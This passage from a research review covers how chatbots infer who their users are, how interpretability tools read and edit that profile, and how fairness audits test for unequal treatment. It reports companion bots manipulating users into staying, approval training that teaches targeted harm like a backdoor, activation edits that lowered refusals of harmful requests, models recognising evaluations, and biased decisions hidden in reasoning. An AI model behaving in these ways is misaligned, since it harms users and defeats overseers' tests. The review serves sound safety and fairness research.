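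The paper reports that these tactics increased engagement by up to 14 times. This amounted to only 82 extra seconds, but an app could repeat the tactic every day. The most effective reply, also one of the mildest, just mentioned "one more thing", and people stayed to find out what it was.

Curiosity and anger explained much of why people kept talking after a manipulative reply, while enjoyment and guilt did not. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations that continued after such a reply and found that 75% of the people had repeated that they were leaving and 43% had answered politely. In a later experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to abandon an app and criticise it to others, so the tactics may not be profitable in the long run.

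The study doesn't show that the apps target lonely people. The simulated users had new accounts or fresh conversations and revealed little about themselves in four messages, so the apps only had to detect a goodbye. A lonely person might find "I need you" much harder to ignore than a paid participant does, but the study didn't compare the two groups.

### Design, training and mirroring

A chatbot may exploit loneliness because someone designed it to. For example, a company can instruct a character to be needy or possessive. The contrast with Flourish suggests that an app's purpose matters, but one wellness app is weak evidence, and a reply alone doesn't show who is responsible for it. The researchers used popular characters on Character.AI, where users create many of the characters, so a character may be possessive because a user made it that way, rather than the company.

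Training that rewards long conversations or approval can unintentionally produce the same behaviour. Williams and colleagues used simulated therapy users to show how rewarding approval can lead to such targeting.

A model can also harm users by mirroring their state of mind, even if it was neither instructed to do so nor rewarded for engagement. Choi and colleagues give the example of a model that infers that a user is paranoid and then reinforces their unfounded fears. This is plausible because models learn from ordinary writing, in which a frightened passage often continues in the same tone. A model that also tends to agree with its user is more likely to reinforce such fears. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which chatbots mirrored the emotional tone of users' messages.

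A model can also use its inference that a user is distressed to help them. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The recommended reply takes the fear seriously but states plainly that no aircraft can do this, then suggests ways to calm down and people to contact. A model that failed to notice the user's state of mind might treat the message as an ordinary question about aircraft.

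Each cause requires different evidence and a different remedy. An investigator can find deliberate design in a character's instructions, which the company can then delete. To identify a by-product of training, the company would need to compare the model before and after it was rewarded for engagement. The remedy is to change the reward. Mirroring should appear before that training and weaken when the researcher removes the signs of fear from the conversation. The remedy is to train the model to respond calmly when the user is afraid.

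### Whether chatbots make people lonelier

Keeping a lonely person in conversation is less worrying when the conversation relieves their loneliness, as it sometimes does. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes research in which an AI companion relieved loneliness better than YouTube or journaling, and about as well as talking to a stranger. In another study, daily texting with an AI companion helped less than texting with a randomly chosen human peer, but the people in the human group had briefly met first, which may have given them an advantage.

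In the largest of the trials, Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Loneliness fell slightly on average, but so did time spent with other people. Because everyone used a chatbot, the trial can't show whether the chatbot caused either change. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as other possible causes.

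*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that participants who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after controlling for where they started on these measures. But participants chose how long to talk, so people who were becoming lonelier may have turned to ChatGPT more. The researchers also hadn't preregistered a question about usage time, only questions about voices and topics.

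The randomised comparisons are more reliable. For the same time spent with the chatbot, people who talked about personal subjects became slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but also less dependent on it. People who used either voice did slightly better on loneliness and dependence than those who used text, although these advantages faded with heavy use.

A longer study of Character.AI users, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), also links heavy use to lower well-being. It surveyed 1,182 people and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. The first link was about 0.17 standard deviations and the second about 0.14. Multiplying them gives the effect of chatbot involvement on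 well-being through reduced time with people, which is only about 0.02.

Even that small effect may not be causal. Zhang and colleagues measured current chatbot use, social contact and well-being in the same survey, so unhappiness could have led people to withdraw and then turn to chatbots. More than 60% of the original participants were also missing from the second survey. In *Chatbot Companionship*, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2024) surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots. They found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness, but personality, the size of someone's social circle and problematic use did.

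Hours of use are therefore a weak signal that someone is lonely, and weaker evidence that the chatbot is the cause. None of these studies tested what happens when a chatbot detects loneliness and acts on it. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to encourage emotionally reliant users to spend time with other people. Researchers could test whether this works by randomly assigning lonely users to this version or one that only keeps them company, and comparing how often each group sees friends.

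## Reading the profile inside the model

Researchers have built tools to read the latent profile from the model's activations, because neither a product classifier's labels nor the chat model's own answers reliably show what the model has inferred about a user. The table lists four kinds of tool, starting with the simplest.

| Tool | Input | Output | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations from a fixed point in the conversation | A score for one attribute | Accuracy on new conversations |
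| Question-answering decoder | Activations and a question | An answer in words | Agreement with the model's revealed beliefs, and steering |
| Belief Self-Distillation | Activations from the end of the conversation | 128 numbers that summarise the user | Whether those numbers give a second copy of the model the same beliefs |
| Natural language autoencoder | Activations for one token | A description in words | Whether a second model can rebuild the activations from the description |

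### Probes

Language models process text in a series of layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that many of these studies use, each layer produces 4,096 numbers for every token. A probe for sex multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

P(woman) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. Training adjusts w and b until the probe gives the right answer as often as possible on labelled conversations.

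Running a probe takes so little computation that a company could probably do it on every message. But someone first has to choose an attribute and collect labelled examples, so a probe for age can't show that the model represents the user as gullible.

The labels used to train the probe also need care. Suppose a model assumes that a male nurse is a woman. An auditor wants the probe to report "woman", because that assumption shapes the model's answers. But a probe trained on users' real sex may pick up other traces in the activations and correctly report "man", hiding the model's mistake. Training on the model's revealed beliefs avoids this, though researchers must first work out what its answers assume about each user.

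### Transluce's decoder

Choi and colleagues at Transluce trained a decoder that answers questions such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" The decoder is a copy of the model under study with a small set of extra weights. It receives the model's activations in place of ordinary words, followed by the question.

The researchers made the training data in four steps:

1. They listed 80 attributes, such as marital status and exercise habits, with 3 to 20 possible values each.
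2. For each value, they generated background instructions that gave it away, such as a note that the user exercises a few times a month. They paired these with questions whose answers should depend on it, such as how many calories to eat a day.
3. They kept a pair only if the model's answer revealed the intended belief. For Llama 3.1 8B, about 79,000 of 399,000 pairs passed.
4. They recorded the activations for the user's question, and wrote questions and answers about the belief for the decoder to learn from.

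They then ran two tests. The consistency test checks whether the decoder's answer matches the model's revealed belief. In the control test, they steer the model by changing its activations until the decoder gives a different answer, such as "male" instead of "female", and check whether the model's replies change too.

Choi and colleagues used conversations from PRISM for a realistic consistency test. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to write a made-up Wikipedia entry and an obituary for each user, and kept the conversations in which both texts implied the same gender. The decoder identified the user's real gender correctly 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the model directly. The decoder's answer matched the gender implied by the model's texts 73% of the time, more often than that of a probe trained on users' real gender. The gap between 61% and 73% is encouraging because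 the decoder is supposed to report what the model assumes, even when that is wrong.

The decoder is still wrong about the model's inference in 27% of cases. An auditor might use it to sort users by whether the model infers they are women or men, then compare the advice the two groups get. If the groups are equally large and errors are equally common in both, 27% of the users in each sorted group will belong in the other. The measured difference in advice will then be only 46% of the real one (0.73 − 0.27). An auditor with many conversations could correct for this, but the decoder isn't accurate enough to tell an individual user what the model has inferred about them.

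Asking worked much worse on the larger Llama 3.1 70B. On PRISM, the model's decoder identified users' gender 47% of the time, compared with 26% for an open question to the model and 6% for a multiple-choice question. Presumably the larger model more often declined to guess. The decoder itself did about as well as a coin toss, so the comparison mainly shows that asking becomes less useful when a model is reluctant to answer. Choi and colleagues could not check the 70B model's revealed beliefs on PRISM, because all the follow-up questions they tried biased its answers.

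The control test revealed a difference between two decoders that had looked equally good, one reading a single middle layer and the other reading every layer. When the researchers adjusted the activations to change the every-layer decoder's answer, the model's behaviour usually changed too. It changed much less when they did the same with the single-layer decoder. A decoder can therefore read an attribute fairly accurately from a part of the activations that has little effect on the model's replies.

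Choi and colleagues also changed the model without using the decoder. They found small sets of neurons, the individual units in a layer, that influenced which country the model assigned to a user: 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. Strengthening the France neurons made the model more likely to name France as the user's country, even if the user had written about something like kimchi stew. The decoder's answer shifted too, although nobody had trained it on such changes.

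### Making a decoder's answers easier to check

A decoder's answer is hard to trace to anything in the activations. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this by restricting the decoder's input. For each token, an encoder picks the 16 most active of 32,768 learned concepts and passes only those to the decoder. An automated system labels every concept, so an auditor can look up what an answer was based on.

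With enough training, this restricted decoder did about as well as one that saw all the activations on users' gender and age, two attributes left out of its training on user beliefs. The concept labels can be odd, however. The relevant concepts included words such as "her" and "girl" for one user the model inferred was a woman, but were the names Jeff and Luis for a user it inferred was a man. An auditor can see why those names would lead to "male", but they hardly explain how the model represented him.

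Activation oracles are decoders trained more broadly, to answer questions on any subject. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated one on a model that was playing a guessing game and had to avoid saying a secret word. The oracle identified the word, "tree", and the aim of the game from the model's activations. Such an oracle could in principle answer questions about a user that it wasn't specifically trained to answer, such as whether the model expects the user to check its work.

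These oracles still make things up and give vague answers, as Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, acknowledge. Their improved training nearly doubled the overall score on their own benchmark, from 0.24 to 0.44 on a scale adjusted for chance, but they describe the gain in ability as marginal. They found two ways to get more out of an unreliable oracle:

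- Ask several times. On secret words, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. Keeping only answers that came up in at least eight of ten attempts left 19.4% of the cases, but 94.3% of those answers were right.
- Look at the probability behind a yes-or-no answer. On a sycophancy test, an oracle that tended to say "No" whatever the question was right only half the time. But if it compared a sycophantic example with an ordinary one, it would give "Yes" a higher probability for the sycophantic one 83% of the time.

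Repetition helps with random errors, but it wouldn't help if the oracle made the same stereotyped guess about a nurse's sex every time. An oracle can also miss things consistently. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes blind spots, in which an oracle fails to report a concept that is present in the activations. An answer of "no sign that the model thinks the user is vulnerable" is therefore weaker evidence than a clear yes.

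### Belief Self-Distillation

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, from September 2026, aims to compress the latent profile into a short list of numbers that researchers can both read and edit. The method uses two copies of the same model and leaves their weights unchanged:

1. The researchers show the model a conversation *c* and ask multiple-choice questions about the user, with several wordings and orders of the options. For each attribute *a*, averaging the answers gives a set of probabilities, b(c, a), such as 80% woman and 20% man.
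2. They take the activations h at the end of the conversation and compress them into a user vector, v = Ah. This reduces 4,096 numbers to 128.
3. A second copy of the model gets the questions but not the conversation. The researchers add Bv to its activations, so v is its only information about this user. Its answers give a second set of probabilities, b̂(c, a).
4. Training adjusts A and B to bring the two sets of answers as close together as possible.

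The training loss is the average gap between them over all conversations and attributes:

L = average of D(b ‖ b̂), where D(b ‖ b̂) = Σ b × log(b / b̂), summed over the possible answers.

This gap, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the answers match exactly. If the first copy gives 80% to "woman" and the second gives 50%, the divergence is about 0.19. If the second gives 75%, it falls to about 0.007. Since the second copy never sees the conversation, the loss can fall only if the 128 numbers carry what the model inferred about the user.

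The researchers trained this on about 58,000 texts, roughly half of them real conversations and half prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The 13 attributes included income, politics, and whether the user seemed hostile or had bad intentions. Probes on the short vector did almost as well as probes on the full activations, and steering with the short vector worked much better than steering with the full activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, it changed the model's inference about the user in 78% of cases, compared with 21% for the full activations and 13% for a random change of equal size.

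When the researchers changed one attribute, the model's answers about the other attributes also changed 37% of the time on average. So if an auditor changes a user's inferred gender from female to male and the model recommends a higher salary, this might be because the model now also assumes a higher income.

In the most striking edit, the researchers shifted Llama 3.1 8B's representation of the user's intent from bad to good. The model's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 98% to 62%, although the wording of the requests was unchanged. Random changes had a much weaker effect, and so did changing the represented gender of the user. It is less clear that the edit changed intent specifically, because the directions for intent, hostility, trust in AI and tolerance of AI errors almost coincided in all three models. The researchers might equally have changed a general representation of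 the user as someone who calls for less caution.

### Stated cues and natural conversation

Earlier probes often learned from prompts that stated or strongly hinted at who the user was. The same paper tested how well such probes work on real conversations. The researchers created 15,000 examples by putting a cue about the user before ordinary requests, and trained probes on the activations. They then tested the probes on natural conversations, scoring them against what the model believed about the user. The scores are macro-F1, which weights each possible value of an attribute equally and has a maximum of 1.

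| Model | Trained and tested on stated cues | Trained on stated cues, tested on natural chats | Trained and tested on natural chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

A probe that is near-perfect on planted cues can therefore be nearly useless on real users, which is a problem for any dashboard built on demographic probes. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, because one test was scored against the planted cue and the other against the model's own opinion. But probes trained on natural conversations did much better on them, so the information was present in the model.

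The method learns from the model's answers to questions about the user, whereas Transluce's decoder learned from the assumptions in the model's ordinary replies. If a model answers that it has no view of a user's ethnicity but treats users differently because of it, a vector trained on those answers could miss this. Researchers also have to choose the attributes in advance, so the vector may leave out any they didn't think to ask about.

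### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic's approach doesn't need a list of attributes or a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models together. The first, the verbaliser, turns the activations for one token into a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, sees only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the original numbers. The loss is the squared distance between the original activations h and the rebuilt ones ĥ:

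L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖².

A description that leaves out something important makes the activations harder to rebuild, so training favours informative descriptions. After training, the reconstructor recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. The two models could have developed a private code that only looks like English. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, reordered them and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

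The method proved useful before the release of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one such conversation, which involved suicide and self-harm, the descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user was a non-native English speaker whose first language was Russian. This assumption appeared in the descriptions before the prompt mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

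Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then looked at five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the descriptions referred to the language of the eventual reply well before the reply began, and rarely to other foreign languages. The researchers suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. Such examples could teach a model to pick up on hints of the user's "real" language. The researchers later found training data of exactly this kind. The match is unlikely to be a coincidence, but retraining the model without those examples would test the cause directly.

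The most useful part of this case for oversight is that nobody had to suspect the answer beforehand. An auditor using a probe would have needed one for native language, and an auditor using an activation oracle would have had to ask about it. A leading question is also risky, because an oracle asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian may answer yes just because the idea is plausible.

The descriptions are often wrong in their details. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. General themes were more reliable than names and quotations, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that didn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check accuracy only for claims about the text itself. If, according to a description, the model represents the user as a lonely widow, an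 auditor can check whether the conversation mentions a husband, but can't directly check whether the model had formed that representation.

One partial check is to edit the description, have the reconstructor turn the original and edited versions back into activations, and steer the model with the difference. The researchers tried this on a poem in which Claude was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". When they changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, Claude ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. The same technique could test a claim about a user, for example by changing "Russian speaker" to "English speaker" and checking which language the model replies in.

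The method needs a lot of compute, which limits how widely anyone can use it. Most of the method's training for Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model, took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. It then generates about 500 tokens to describe a single token of the original conversation. Reading every token becomes impractical in conversations longer than about 10,000 tokens, so auditors have to choose which parts to examine. A company could use these descriptions to find a problem, then train a probe, which needs little compute to run, to look for it everywhere.

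### What the words alone can predict

One objection to all of these tools is that they may only be picking up information in the text of the conversation. Garg tested this on the probes behind TalkTuner, which infer a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama 2's activations. He trained simple classifiers on counts of words, word pairs and short strings of letters in the same conversations, without using a language model. The table gives their accuracy. The reading probes used activations recorded after a prompt about the user, and the control probes used activations from the end of the user's message.

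| Attribute | Always guessing the commonest group | Word counts | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Gender | 50% | 92% | 94% | 91% |
| Education | 33% | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 96% | 97% | 95% |

The classifiers based on word counts did as well as the probes, within the margin of error for the reading probes. The clues were explicit in the text because language models had played the users. When Garg trained the classifiers on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested them on conversations written by Llama 2, accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, so they had partly learned GPT-3.5's style, not just clues about the user.

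This means those high scores can't be used as evidence that the model forms a picture of its user. But as Garg points out, it doesn't show that the model has no such picture. Everything a model knows about an unfamiliar user comes from the text, so good predictions from the text and good predictions from the model's activations will often agree. The result also doesn't affect the steering experiments, in which changing the activations changed the chatbot's advice. Probes can pass this test. In one comparison, probes for whether a statement is true reached 97% on a new kind of statement, while word counts did no better than chance.

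Decoders have a similar problem, because a decoder could recover the conversation from the activations and answer from that. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) used factual questions, such as which currency a country has, to test the question-answering method that Transluce's decoder uses. With Llama 3.1 8B, the decoder averaged 64%, and so did an ordinary copy of the model that saw the text but no activations. With Ministral 8B, the copy that saw only the text did better, at 68% against 61%. The paper also showed that it is often possible to reconstruct much of the text from the activations.

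A decoder can also fill gaps from its own knowledge. When Li and colleagues used a decoder with knowledge that the model under study lacked, it tended to give its own answers as if they had come from the model. With user profiles, a decoder could similarly recover the word "nurse" from the activations and add a stereotype about nurses itself. This error would be hard to notice with Transluce's design, because the decoder is a copy of the model and probably has the same stereotypes.

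The best evidence against this objection comes from experiments that change the activations but not the text. When Choi and colleagues strengthened the France neurons, the user's words stayed the same, so a tool that only counted words would have given the same answer as before. Their decoder's answer changed along with the model's inference about the user. The experiment covered three countries, one small model and users who had described themselves in stereotypes.

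The Russian replies are a different kind of evidence because the prompts were in English and, at least in the vodka example, the assumption appeared before any plausible clue. Word counts would have been little help. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all of their standard tests, including those on user traits. A fairer test of any of these tools would use real conversations that don't reveal the answer and compare the tool with a text classifier trained to predict what the model has inferred about the user.

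## Testing for unequal treatment from outside the model

Few people can read a closed model's activations, but anyone who can send it messages can test how it treats different users. In a matched-prompt test, an auditor sends the same request many times, changes only the cues about who is asking, and compares the answers. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel et al., 2024) places the method in a tradition of research on job discrimination. In a 2004 experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious applications for thousands of jobs. Applications with names like Emily and Greg had a 50% higher callback rate than those with names like Lakisha and Jamal.

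### How a matched-prompt test works

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot tells women more often than men to accept a first job offer without negotiating. The test has six steps:

1. Choose the attribute and the outcome in advance. Here, they are the user's sex and whether the model advises accepting the offer.
2. Choose the cues. The auditor could use a name, a dialect, a stated identity ("I'm a woman") or an earlier chat.
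3. Hold the request fixed. Both versions describe the same job, pay and qualifications in the same words. Many tests stop after the model's first reply, because a different reply would lead a real user to write a different second message.
4. Ask repeatedly. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a single pair of answers shows very little.
5. Score the answers blind, so that the person or model scoring them doesn't know which cue produced which answer.
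6. Compare the averages.

If an answer scores 1 when it advises accepting the offer and 0 otherwise, then

effect = mean score for women − mean score for men.

Small effects need a lot of answers. If the two true rates are p₁ and p₂, the number needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, at which a test raises a false alarm one time in 20 when there is no difference. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the test finds a real difference of this size four times out of five. Telling a 10% rate from a 12% rate takes about 3,800 answers per group, and telling 10% from 11% takes about 14,700.

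The answers should cover many job offers, because 3,800 answers about one offer would show only how the model handles that offer. An auditor who tests many outcomes also needs a stricter significance threshold, because a 5% threshold applied to 66 kinds of task would produce about three false alarms even if there were no real differences.

### OpenAI's first-person fairness study

First-person fairness is fairness towards the person using the chatbot, such as someone writing their own CV. Earlier research mostly studied fairness towards third parties, such as the applicants whose CVs a company screens.

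Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI tested six models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, on about 1.1 million opening messages from ChatGPT subscribers. They generated replies to each message as if the user had a name common among women or men, or among Asian, Black, Hispanic or White Americans. They gave the model the name through ChatGPT's memory or custom instructions, a short profile that users can write about themselves.

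GPT-4o then compared pairs of replies and judged whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would reinforce a harmful stereotype. At first, the researchers told it which reply had gone to which gender, and it called almost any difference harmful, even when they swapped the genders. They therefore hid the genders, showed it each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

Some pairs look stereotyped by chance. For example, a user asks for "ECE" projects, which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If the model picks each meaning half the time for everyone, a quarter of the pairs will give the woman teaching projects and the man engineering projects, and another quarter will do the opposite. The study therefore reports a net rate:

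net rate = share of stereotyped pairs − share of reversed pairs.

In this example, the net rate is zero.

On random chats, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% for every model. The rate was highest on open-ended tasks. When users asked for a story, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate exceeded 2%, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. The researchers found no significant differences in reply quality by gender or race.

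The gender results are fairly trustworthy because GPT-4o's ratings correlated strongly with people's (0.86). The race results are less trustworthy, since the correlation was only 0.34 for comparisons between Hispanic and White names. The net rates were about twice as high when the name came from memory as when it came from custom instructions. This may be because ChatGPT surrounds custom instructions with standard text stating that the profile is irrelevant to 99% of requests. Testing the model outside ChatGPT could therefore miss a difference that the product creates.

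OpenAI still uses a version of this test. Its mid-2026 safety report for GPT-5.6 describes more than 600 difficult prompts, each following a greeting in which the user gives a typically male or female name. GPT-4o scores the replies, and OpenAI divides the result by ten because it considers the prompts about ten times harder than normal use. This correction is rough because OpenAI chose prompts on which GPT-4o mini, a much older model, had shown a lot of bias, and a newer model could be biased on other tasks. The test also doesn't cover race, age or non-binary users.

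### Different cues give different results

Besides sex and race, a name can also suggest a person's age, religion and social class, so an auditor who compares Emily with Lakisha may be measuring the effect of class as well as race. Other cues have similar problems, and two large audits in 2026 tested how much the choice of cue matters.

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) collected about 10.5 million answers from seven models, using six ways of signalling a user's age, gender or ethnicity. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) sent 14.8 million prompts about health, pay and legal rights to three models, including GPT-5.2. For the first study, the table shows how often each cue led to significant differences between groups. For the second, it shows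 how often GPT-5.2 recognised a user as Black when asked to guess.

| Cue | Significant differences, out of 24 comparisons (Weeber and colleagues) | Users with a Black cue whom GPT-5.2 identified as Black (Tonneau and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated identity | 20, when stated in the user's message | 99.3% |
| Real chat history | 9 | Under 2% |
| Name | 1, when given in the system's instructions | 8.6% to 35.6%, depending on the list of names |
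| Dialect | Not tested | 9.7% |

An auditor who used only names in the system's instructions would have concluded that these models treat everyone much the same, while one who used only stated identities would have found unequal treatment almost everywhere. We can't infer much from either result about how the models treat ordinary users, who rarely state their ethnicity when asking a health question. When a user does state it, the model may reasonably assume that they want it taken into account.

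The direction of a difference can change too. Weeber and colleagues found that models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher for older users who stated their age. Kearney and colleagues, who wrote the salary questions, had found slightly lower recommendations for older users when the only cue was an earlier chat. Neplenbroek and colleagues, using other models and real chats, found slightly lower recommended salaries for younger users.

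Tonneau and colleagues measured how often such reversals happen. In eight of the nine pairings of the three models with the three subjects, at least two cues pointed in clearly opposite directions on race, and the same was true of gender. A single-cue test would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the difference 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender. The majority isn't necessarily right, though. The cues that most often disagreed with it on race were dialect and chat history, which are closer than a note with a user's name to what real users give a model.

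The type of cue the researchers used to signal a user's race affected the answers more than the race it signalled. Cues of the same type shifted the answers in almost the same way whether they signalled a Black or a White user (average correlation 0.98). The correlation fell to about 0.66 when the race was the same but the type of cue differed.

A cue can change an answer without the model identifying the user's group. OLMo 2, a small open model, never identified users as Black from African American English, yet its answers changed more with dialect than those of the other two models. It may have been reacting to grammar or formality. A matched-prompt test would correctly show that these users get different answers, but not whether the model had inferred their race.

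In other cases, the model's guess does seem to matter. GPT-5.2's salary advice differed by about $1,240 depending on which race it inferred. The difference based on the race the researchers had tried to signal was only about $240 and was not statistically significant. The model's health and legal advice showed no such effect.

Both audits recommend using several cues. Tonneau and colleagues also want researchers to check beforehand how strongly each cue signals the group and what else it changes, such as reading level, and then to report the results for each cue separately. Pooling the results could make opposite effects cancel out.

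Leaving out the racial cue doesn't give a neutral baseline, because a model may still assume a race. When given no cue, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 guessed that nearly all users were White, similar to the default guesses that Panda and colleagues found. An auditor who compares Black users with "no cue" users may in effect be comparing them with White users. Comparing the racial groups directly avoids this ambiguity.

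### Realistic chats are harder to match

Real chat histories are the most natural cue to a user's identity, but they also differ in many other ways. Neplenbroek and colleagues largely repeated Kearney and colleagues' experiment with three other models. Where salary advice differed significantly between groups, the gap between the highest and lowest groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. The recommended salary could differ by up to $20,000 between individual chats.

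The subject of the earlier chat explained much more of the difference in salary suggestions than the user's demographics did. People who had talked about luxury travel got higher suggestions, and people who had talked about tight budgets or looking for work got lower ones. In direct comparisons between pairs of users of Google's Gemma 3, a change of topic widened the average salary gap by $173 to $194, while a change of demographic group widened it by $4 to $25.

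However, the topics people discuss vary with age and region. Younger people talk more about job searches, which helps explain why models suggested lower salaries to them. People in Europe and the Americas talk more about pets, and for the same symptoms, models more often told users who had discussed pets to see a doctor. This could amount to indirect discrimination even if the model never infers anyone's age or country.

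An auditor can come closer to isolating the effect of identity by comparing only chats on the same topic. But this also removes part of the difference that real users experience, so a good audit would report the gap both with and without matching by topic. Telling the model to ignore the user's characteristics is not a reliable fix, since it helped only with political questions when Neplenbroek and colleagues tried it.

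### Why these tests can miss targeted harm

The audits above compare large, familiar groups. But training on user approval can teach a model to harm a small group that no auditor has thought of, as in the simulations by Williams and colleagues.

If a model targets 2% of users, a random sample of conversations with n different users has a 0.98ⁿ chance of including no targets. For 100 conversations, that chance is about 13%. An auditor would need 149 conversations for a 95% chance of including at least one target. Even then, one bad reply among 149 would probably look like an ordinary mistake.

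A benchmark that gives the model no information about the user will miss unequal treatment, however many questions it contains. Williams and colleagues compare the targeting of certain users to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a specific trigger. Attackers usually plant backdoors, but ordinary training could create this behaviour.

Matched-prompt tests can also fail. If the targeted users are equally common among women and men, both groups will receive harmful replies at the same rate, and a comparison by sex will show no difference even with a million answers.

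The same harm would be easy to detect if testers knew the right cue. In the invented training example earlier, the rate of harmful replies rose from 1% to about 80% among gameable users. Twenty conversations with such users and 20 with others would almost certainly reveal a difference that large. But it is hard to know which users to compare, since the cue could be something as arbitrary as a favourite colour, and just 20 yes-or-no traits can combine in more than a million ways.

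An auditor who tests 1,000 groups can limit false alarms by dividing the 5% significance threshold by 1,000, which only about triples the number of answers needed from each group. Detecting small differences in small groups is the bigger problem, because an auditor who samples at random needs about 190,000 conversations to get 3,800 from a group that makes up 2% of users.

### Looking for groups nobody thought to test

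One remedy is to test models on long, realistic conversations, which contain many of the incidental details that might trigger targeting. Realism also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol very rarely reasoned about how it would be graded when it was given simulated ChatGPT traffic, but did so much more often in some artificial tests, especially impossible coding tasks. This measure covers only the model's written reasoning, so it would miss a model that recognises a test without mentioning it.

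Independent researchers can get realistic conversations from volunteers. Zaman and Garimella's collection of ChatGPT histories came from 1,057 people. If those people were typical users, a harm that targets 2% of users would affect about 21 of them. Researchers could add the same request to the end of each history and look for unusually bad answers. But people in a crisis may be less willing to donate their chats.

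Auditors can also automate the search for differences between groups. Eloundou and colleagues built a tool that compares the answers given to two known groups. GPT-4o reads batches of seven prompts with both replies and suggests patterns, then checks each pattern across thousands of pairs. For example, it judged that the reply to the woman used simpler language in 52.1% of pairs. People often disagreed with its judgements of simplicity, so such findings need human checks.

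An auditor could look for targeting by collecting harmful replies first and then checking what the users who got them have in common. The auditor would need to test any pattern on new conversations, because a search through enough traits will turn up some patterns by chance.

The best place to search is the conversations used in training, since they contain whatever cues the model learned from. Williams and colleagues point out that only the company that trained the model can normally do this. OpenAI already does something similar for banned content. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it estimated how often the model would produce such content in conversations resembling real traffic. To find targeting, a company would also have to break the results down by what each conversation reveals about the user. This conflicts with privacy, because OpenAI first removes identifying details from the traffic.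 If one of those details triggers the harmful behaviour, the test could miss it even though it continues in the product.

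## What internal readings add to outside tests

An outside test can show that a model treats two groups differently, but it often can't show whether the model's inferences about them are the cause. Reading and editing the model's activations can help answer that question. When researchers have tried both approaches on the same models, outside tests have usually been better at finding a problem, and internal methods have been more useful for explaining it.

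### Hiring decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models decide which job applicants to interview, using 111 real CVs from information technology. They changed the names on the CVs to suggest a Black or White, male or female applicant, and instructed the models not to discriminate. The models were assessing applicants rather than users, but an auditor could use the same methods to study a user's latent profile.

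When the prompt contained little more than the CV, the models showed almost no bias. Bias appeared when the researchers added realistic details, such as the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently in favour of Black applicants over White ones and women over men. With Meta's description, for example, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 points. This gap disappeared when the models had to reason before deciding, but there was again a gap when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

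The models' reasoning did not reveal this. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when only the demographic cue changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender as a factor.

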